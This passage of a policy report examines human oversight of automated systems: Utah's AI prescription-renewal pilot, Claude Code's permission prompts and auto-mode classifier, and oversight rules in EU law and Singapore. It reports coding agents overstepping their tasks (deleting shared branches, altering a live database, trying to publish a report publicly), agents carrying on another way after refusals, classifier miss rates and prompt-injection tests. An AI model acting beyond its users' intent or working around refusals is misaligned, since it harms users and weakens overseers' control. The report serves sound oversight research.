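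Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm. The doctors who disagreed wanted more information, such as a lab result, and many of those patients would have been fine. An unnecessary refusal can also cause harm if the patient runs out of pills. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. An AI that doctors disagree with slightly more often could still leave patients better off if it reaches people who would otherwise go without their medicine.

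About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is mildly reassuring, but doctors were approving every renewal, three months is a short time for slow harms to appear, and a patient who had a bleed might not think to report it to an AI office. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Measuring harm and benefit properly would require tracking patients' health and comparing it with that of similar patients who renewed in the usual way, ideally in a randomised trial like the one in breast screening.

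### When a test record stops applying

In phase one, the AI and a doctor work together, so a lack of incidents provides little evidence about the safety of the AI alone, because the doctor may have prevented harm. The cases where doctors questioned a renewal are more relevant, because they can be used to estimate what would have happened to those patients without a doctor's intervention. Doctronic's analysis of these disagreements rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

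A record also covers only one version of the software. Doctronic plans to update its software regularly and use clinical outcomes to train it. Its other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it escalated too cautiously. This could help many patients, but the AI would be approving cases that used to go to a doctor, and the first 250 patients provide no evidence of how it handles those cases alone. Rerunning the stored conversations through the new version would be an easy first check, and doctors could then approve the newly eligible renewals for a while.

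Adding new drugs raises the same problem. Pavelle hopes to include injectable diabetes drugs and GLP-1 weight-loss drugs once the system proves safe. But a thousand good renewals of blood-pressure pills don't show that the chatbot asks the right questions about injectable drugs.

The evidence from before the launch was even less relevant to renewing prescriptions. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Its founders co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a sore throat doesn't test whether the AI would notice that a patient should stop a drug they have taken for years.

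The patients can change even if the software and the drug list don't. The office notes that people choose to use the service, for reasons nobody has measured. Early users may be unusually healthy or organised, and later ones may know less about their own medicines. Some patients may also learn which answers get a refill. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state believes its safeguards protect typical users.

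Restarting the count of 250 after every small change would be excessive. A workable compromise is to record which model version, drugs and kinds of patient each reviewed case covers, and to return to full review only for the part that changed. The agreement doesn't require this. It bases progress from one phase to the next on the number of patients and has no rule for returning to an earlier phase.

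### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, it said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

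The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the state could change or cancel it at any time. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

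That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, renewals without a doctor. Officials also didn't say what result would be good enough to begin phase two.

The board's description of a refill is also somewhat idealised. According to the office's memo, covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, though national data on this are limited. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without reaching the prescriber. The AI may well ask more questions than a busy clinic does, but a clinic can usually look up the patient's last blood test.

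The office considered requiring access to full health records or a video visit, but decided this would shut out too many people, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. Instead it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask patients who decline both to explain why. The pilot could help people with no regular doctor the most, but nobody else is checking their health.

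The office defended this choice by arguing that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which full records matter most. But in the same memo it proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring lab results for patients on certain blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure pill. These changes are sensible and suggest that the board had valid concerns about the original list. The state has since removed one drug and set up a working group with the board.

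Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises an article in which Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, assessed the programme. She thought its safeguards were meaningful and that it might become a promising model. But she found little evidence from before the launch and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. She also worried that patients would lose a reason to see their doctor, who may use an expiring prescription to get them in for a check-up.

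Since Mello's article appeared in March, the state has published early results and started an outside evaluation, and she now sits on its healthcare AI advisory group. Her concern about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received, will matter more once doctors stop approving each renewal.

Mello also asked who would pay for a mistake. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company carries the same responsibility as a doctor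 who signs a prescription.

A draft law that the office published on 24 November 2026 would settle part of this. Nonalgorithmic explains that whoever controls an AI system that acts before a clinician's review could be sued for malpractice like a healthcare provider. Review would count as "meaningful" only if a clinician judged the individual case before the result reached the patient. Checking a sample or checking afterwards wouldn't count, so phases two and three wouldn't qualify. Systems that work this way could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. The draft also excludes review by clinicians who have too little time or information to judge the case, which could disqualify even a phase-one approval if the doctor couldn't see the relevant lab results.

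## Coding agents: from approving each command to automatic checks

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands on the developer's computer, looks at the results and tries again until the task seems done. One session can involve hundreds of actions.

Most of these actions are harmless or easy to undo, since developers keep earlier versions of their code. But an agent that can run commands can also wipe a database or publish private code. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, logs such incidents among its own staff, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a few. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Another tried to restructure a live database. Both were working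 on the user's task but went further than the user intended.

The usual safeguard was a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default asked the user for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). This put the user in the loop, since the agent waited until the user responded.

### Approval fatigue

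Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Many users had also written rules so broad that almost any command could run without a prompt.

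**Approval fatigue** is the decline in attention that comes from approving too many requests, similar to alert fatigue among doctors. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, since most people don't like admitting that they approve requests without reading them. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent.

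Reading the approval prompt doesn't always help, because it usually shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (a few reports involved both).

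### How the automatic check works

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and it has since extended this to all plans. In auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to allow risky actions in place of the user.

Anthropic's *permission modes* sets out the order of the checks. Rules that forbid an action apply first. Reading files and editing code inside the project folder mostly need no further check, since the user can undo an edit. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network. The classifier assesses how much harm the action could do and whether the user asked for it. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise a mass deletion. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's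 explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision.

An early version checked actions in two stages and had the same trade-off as hospital alerts. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, a fast, cautious first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut false alarms to 0.4%. But it also cleared some actions that should have been blocked, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

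When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so a run of three suggests a persistent cause. According to Anthropic, the classifier usually lacks some information about the company's systems. But the agent may also be repeatedly attempting something it shouldn't.

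Some runs, such as a job that starts automatically at night, have no user to ask. In those runs, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier doesn't return a decision, which is the safer default.

The user has moved from being in the loop to being over it. They can interrupt the agent at any time, Claude Code asks for their input after repeated blocks, and they can review the finished code. OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the change with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would previously have interrupted someone. An AI reviewer denied seven of them, the agent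 found a safer alternative for four, and the other three reached a person.

### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

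The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
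| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. (Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop.)

In the payments example at the start, approval beat supervision only if the approver caught more than 72% of the bad invoices, a rate far higher than these testers achieved.

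### Adding a person behind the classifier

A cautious company might keep the classifier and have a person approve every command it allows. In this experiment, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If each session had 50 prompts, people would have read more than 52,000 prompts to catch the six dangerous commands that only they stopped, or nearly 8,800 prompts for each one. Real work has far fewer dangerous commands than one per session, so people would have to read even more prompts for each one they caught.

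People also did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5.2% of those 116, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. If the two checks had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. Presumably some dangerous commands are hard for both people and AI to recognize.

Who makes the final decision matters even more. If users could overrule the classifier with a click, a command would be stopped only if the classifier flagged it and the user rejected it. With testers behaving as they did in the experiment, this setup would have stopped 137 commands (13%) and lost nearly all of the classifier's benefit.

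A real user would probably take a rare warning more seriously than the fiftieth routine prompt, but it is unclear how much more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. For another group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, which included all seven oversteps. This group blocked only 53.9% of the oversteps, even though most of the actions it reviewed deserved a refusal. The prompts didn't advise for or against anything, though, so a clear warning might have helped. Some of the oversteps were also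 mild. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about their flight.

A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This meant they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they blocked only about 40% of the oversteps.

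Claude Code mostly avoids the problem by returning a blocked action to the agent instead of the user. Users can approve a blocked action afterwards, but they have to find it in a list. The classifier never approves actions in a few categories, such as sending private code outside the company, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The weak point is that after three blocks, Claude Code falls back to asking the user, who may be distracted, about the action the classifier has just flagged as dangerous.

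*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. Past a certain point, sending the reviewer more cases reduces overall safety, because each one uses attention that a later case may need. The reviewer is simulated, but the testers' fall from 17% to 5% suggests that the effect is real.

### How far the result carries over

The testers had no stake in the code and didn't know the project well enough to notice that a command was out of place, so developers working on their own systems might do better. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. But the testers may also have had an advantage, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

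The people in Yan's study who decided on every action caught more than four times as large a share of oversteps as Anthropic's testers, although they weren't software professionals. Their session was short, the prompts described each action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions were oversteps. A low detection rate therefore stems partly from the design, and a developer who sees few prompts, each with a description of what the action will do, could plausibly catch far more than 13.6%.

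In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, points out that the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands. He accepts that an automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" all day, but he worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. By the 3/n rule, the success rate of such attacks is below about 0.4% if the 720 runs are independent. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Willison wants independent confirmation, and would rather run agents where they can't reach anything worth stealing or destroying. Like a hard block,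 this protects the user even if the classifier misses something.

Whether the classifier's 11% miss rate is good enough also depends on how much more the agents do. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so an agent in auto mode could attempt almost eight times as many before the user was worse off. Companies that use auto mode complete only about 25% more code changes. But a careful reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous commands misses less than twice as many as the classifier, and agents that work through the night could easily attempt enough extra commands for the classifier to let through more than that reviewer would.

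Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. Some of its customers do so. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each step by hand. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these success stories, but the habit makes sense because attention lasts longer when there are few prompts and each of them matters.

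### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

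People were working on their own projects in these sessions, so the complaint that testers had nothing to lose doesn't apply. But the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. So the 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions, and the share among all sessions must be much lower.

The selection of flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. Then 6.3% of 100 is about six harmful sessions and 2.4% of 300 is about seven, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for example, the safety systems flagged attempts that the classifier then blocked. Users also chose their own mode, and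 those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The figures are consistent with the experiment, which is stronger evidence.

### Reviewing plans instead of single commands

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts.

Users can reject a plan for reasons other than danger. The button for rejecting one reads "No, keep planning", and a user might press it because they'd like a different design or forgot to mention something. The 39% therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they are 13 times better at overseeing plans. To learn whether they also catch dangers, someone would have to plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with the prompts.

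People will probably do better with plans than with individual commands, because a plan requires one decision instead of dozens and is written in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give users the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives them the least. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. For example, whether deleting a folder is acceptable depends on whether the plan was to replace it or keep it.

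A plan also lets users reject a whole approach instead of refusing commands one at a time. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits they had set. Changing the plan can resolve that uncertainty.

Many developers already work like this. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that some do most of their supervision during planning, and have one agent criticise another's plan until the two agree. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic usage data showing that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users change from gates for each command to switches for the session.

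However, a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but the classifier stopped it. The plan would not have included that step, because the agent turned to it only after the upload failed. Plan review and automatic checks therefore catch different faults, and it seems sensible to have people judge the direction of the work and software check each action. The danger is that users approve a good plan and then assume the agent followed it.

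### The case that agents wear out their overseers

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving commands out of fatigue is one symptom of a wider problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get the work done and supervise the agent at the same time, which means keeping track of its plan, tools and results when they arrive faster than anyone can read them. The more of the work the agent does, the less the user practises it or knows the code. This is the irony Bainbridge described, and automation bias adds to the problem.

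They also predict that the problem could reinforce itself, though they have not measured this. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond. Tired users approve quickly, and if a company counts quick approval as success, training will favour whatever gets it, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then have even less reason to look closely. This prediction gives companies a reason not to treat approvals as evidence of good work.

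Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Design of decisions | Users review a finished batch of related changes, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of oversight | The company plants known errors and counts how many users catch |
| Training | Developers regularly do the work without AI |
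| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Roles | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it |

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem because a tired overseer won't read them. They also argue that better-aligned AI won't make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on user preferences relies on the same tired judgement.

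The argument is strongest on fatigue, where Anthropic's own data now support it. The evidence that using agents erodes skill over the long run is thinner and includes self-reports and early studies. Their call for friction also faces the problem that people who find prompts annoying turn them off, as in a quarter of Claude Code sessions. Trębacz and colleagues saw Codex users do the same. Friction probably works only if it's rare, which is a reason to let software handle the routine checks. But users will then be less familiar with what the agent is doing when it needs their help.

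Separating the roles is hard for a developer who works alone and wants the task finished. In a team, a colleague can review the finished change before it joins the main code, and by default the classifier blocks the agent from merging a change that no human has approved. This human check near the end of the process may also be weakening. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which changes co-written by AI went into the code faster, and with fewer comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone. A team could test whether its reviewers are still reading the changes by occasionally planting a harmless but obvious fault in one, and blocking that fault from the main code even if somebody approves it.

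## What the law and researchers require of oversight

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Most of the systems in the earlier sections fall outside this duty, but Article 14 of the Act will cover AI that reads breast X-rays because it is a medical device. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, and the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Coding agents and software that pays suppliers aren't on the high-risk list. Article 14 is a useful standard even where it doesn't apply, because it is one of the few laws that specify what an overseer must be able to do.

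### Article 14, clause by clause

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text) requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use (paragraph 1). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider can either build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it (paragraph 3).

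Paragraph 4 of Article 14 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column gives earlier cases in which people lacked a similar ability, although Article 14 did not apply to any of those cases.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knight's monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit |
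| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Pilots shut down an engine because of one false warning |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A nurse took a barcode scan as proof of the right dose |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use an output, or override or reverse it | Citigroup's IT team sought approval before cancelling an order |
| 4(e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Waymo's cars stopped at intersections during a blackout |

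Clause 4(b) names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced only one of their two kinds of error, so awareness isn't enough. A provider might try to satisfy the clause with a warning in the manual, but it would do more good to design the software so that radiologists, for example, see an image before they see the AI's marks.

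Clause 4(e) sets no time limit. A stop button that works in one second is useless if the overseer needs ten minutes to realise they should press it. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 presumably rules this out, but a company that reads only the list could miss it.

Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Together the two articles cover much of what this report calls corrective capacity, although neither mentions how many overseers a deployer needs.

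### When the duties begin

Article 14 was due to take effect for the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. It will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 26 follows the same schedule. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

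Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Exempting an unchanged system with a long record makes some sense, although the record is little evidence that anyone could stop a failure. The exemption could also discourage improvements, since a company might lose it by redesigning an old system to make it easier to oversee.

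### Can exception-based oversight satisfy Article 14?

Paragraphs 1 to 4 don't require a person to approve every output. Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the Act's sense is a corrective role, so the overseer needn't be involved in each decision.

Paragraph 5 supports their reading. It adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule would be largely redundant if the rest of the article already required human approval.

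The word "separately" matters because a second check that merely follows the first adds little, as the UCSF overdose showed. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may be missing in some cases where a false match could get someone arrested.

For other systems, clause 4(a) is probably the main obstacle to exception-based oversight. A clerk who sees only flagged invoices can't monitor the system's operation or override unflagged payments. A company would have a better case for compliance if someone also checked a random sample of unflagged invoices and could halt the whole process.

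Exception-based oversight can probably satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act if the company has evidence about the cases nobody flags. How much evidence it needs is unclear, and courts haven't ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example. A company may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

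Article 22 of the GDPR is a bigger problem for exception-based oversight than Article 14 of the AI Act. Suppose a bank's system handles 10,000 loan applications and refers 300 to staff. Any refusal among the other 9,700 is based solely on automated processing, however capable the staff are, so the bank needs one of Article 22's three exceptions.

The right to demand human intervention also lets applicants escalate their own cases. They may have information the system lacks, for example that an unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name. But few people will complain about a loan they shouldn't have got, and some who were wrongly refused won't know that they can object.

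Baum and Laux note that Article 22 of the GDPR, on its wording, depends on whether a human was part of the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether the overseer is effective. A clerk who rubber-stamps refusals might therefore satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14. This reading slightly understates what Article 22 requires, since European data-protection authorities have long held that token involvement doesn't count.

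In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose credit scores lenders used to decide whom to lend to. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employee's sign-off therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22 if the score largely determines the result. To show that its staff really decide, a lender would need evidence of how often they depart from the score and why.

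### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

Singapore relies on guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. When a member of parliament asked whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory rules, the digital ministry's written answer described the framework as guidance and referred him to an earlier reply (MDDI, 2026).

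IMDA states that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends checkpoints where an agent needs approval, including before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when the agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its task. Users can add their own checkpoints.

This partly fills the empty cell in Singapore's 2020 matrix, because an irreversible action can need approval even if it rarely goes wrong. But IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments. Taken literally, that would have the clerk in the invoice example approving a million payments a year again. Elsewhere the framework gives a more workable example, requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, but this would still miss a fraudster who stays below it.

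One of its case studies shows how an organisation can set limits in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the records the agent may use and a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The ceiling applies even if nobody is watching, but it can't prevent a mistake that leaves the total unchanged.

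IMDA also advises denying an action by default if the people who approve it can't be reached. This works for payments, which can usually wait, but much less well for a car at a busy intersection, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

IMDA suggests checking on approvers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It warns that a low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean people are rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If ten of 1,000 payment requests are fraudulent, a clerk who rejects nine of the frauds has the same 0.9% rejection rate as one who approves all ten and rejects nine good requests at random.

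### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet all four:

- **Causal power**: they have the means to intervene and reduce the risk. A clerk who can't halt the bank run lacks it.
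- **Epistemic access**: they know enough to recognise the risk and deal with it. Doctors who review renewals in Utah without recent lab results may lack it.
- **Self-control**: they are in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- **Fitting intentions**: they are motivated to do the job properly. A developer who mainly wants the task finished may not be.

Because each condition is necessary, more of one can't make up for the lack of another. For example, better explanations won't help an overseer who can't stop the system. In practice, though, a condition can be partly met, since a tired overseer still catches some faults. It may be more useful to ask how much each condition raises the chance that someone notices a fault (d in the earlier formula) or corrects it in time (c).

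Article 14 deals fairly well with causal power and epistemic access. It touches on self-control only through automation bias, and it doesn't mention motivation.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes the process of oversight rather than the person doing it. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effects. This cycle runs in three layers, much like those in the hospital described earlier. The real-time layer covers single outputs, the systemic layer covers patterns across many outputs, and the compliance layer covers laws and contracts. Someone who finds a problem they can't fix should be able to pass it to another layer.

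The framework sets three requirements for monitoring: the information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it, and they have to interpret it correctly. These requirements help explain why warnings failed in earlier cases. Knight's staff failed at detection because they didn't read the emails about the router, and the Air France crew failed at interpretation, so more alerts wouldn't have solved either problem.

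To intervene, an overseer must be capable of acting, which includes having the authority and being willing to use it, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two people shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other. The framework is good at exposing gaps like this, but it doesn't set how fast or accurate an overseer has to be.

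### What overseers say about the work

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), a three-month field study, suggests that motivation is hard to sustain in oversight work. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. This was aggregate review, since the tutors read the conversations after they had ended.

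The tutors had plenty of freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive. They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. Above all, the tutors couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and the course used it to update the assistant only once during the study.

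The researchers then changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and write directly to students. Filtering made the work more stimulating and sharing created a sense of community, but the tutors still doubted that their interventions mattered. Better software can't remove that doubt if the organisation doesn't act on what overseers report.

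The study shows that people can lose interest in oversight within weeks, even when the workload is light. However, eight tutors on one course can't represent overseers in general, and the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught.

In the earlier workshops by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. These approaches are a form of exception-based oversight in which the overseer, not the system, chooses the exceptions. They depend on the overseer knowing the subject well enough to guess where the errors will be.

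### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they do too little good and also cause harm. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. Requiring oversight anyway makes a flawed system look safe, so a government agency can adopt an algorithm it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

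Madeleine Clare Elish, another researcher, calls such an overseer a "moral crumple zone" because the overseer absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Uber crash in Tempe is a partial example. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors didn't charge the company. The driver had been distracted, so the blame had some basis, but Uber's decisions had made that distraction more likely.

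Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public should be able to review the justification and the evidence.

The evidence in earlier sections supports much of Green's argument. Testers who had to approve a coding agent's commands refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so a law requiring their approval would have given users little protection. But pharmacists who received alerts about kidney function reduced dosing errors, and people in Parasuraman's experiment monitored very well when monitoring was their only task. Green's argument is therefore strongest against rules that require a human regardless of what that person has to do.

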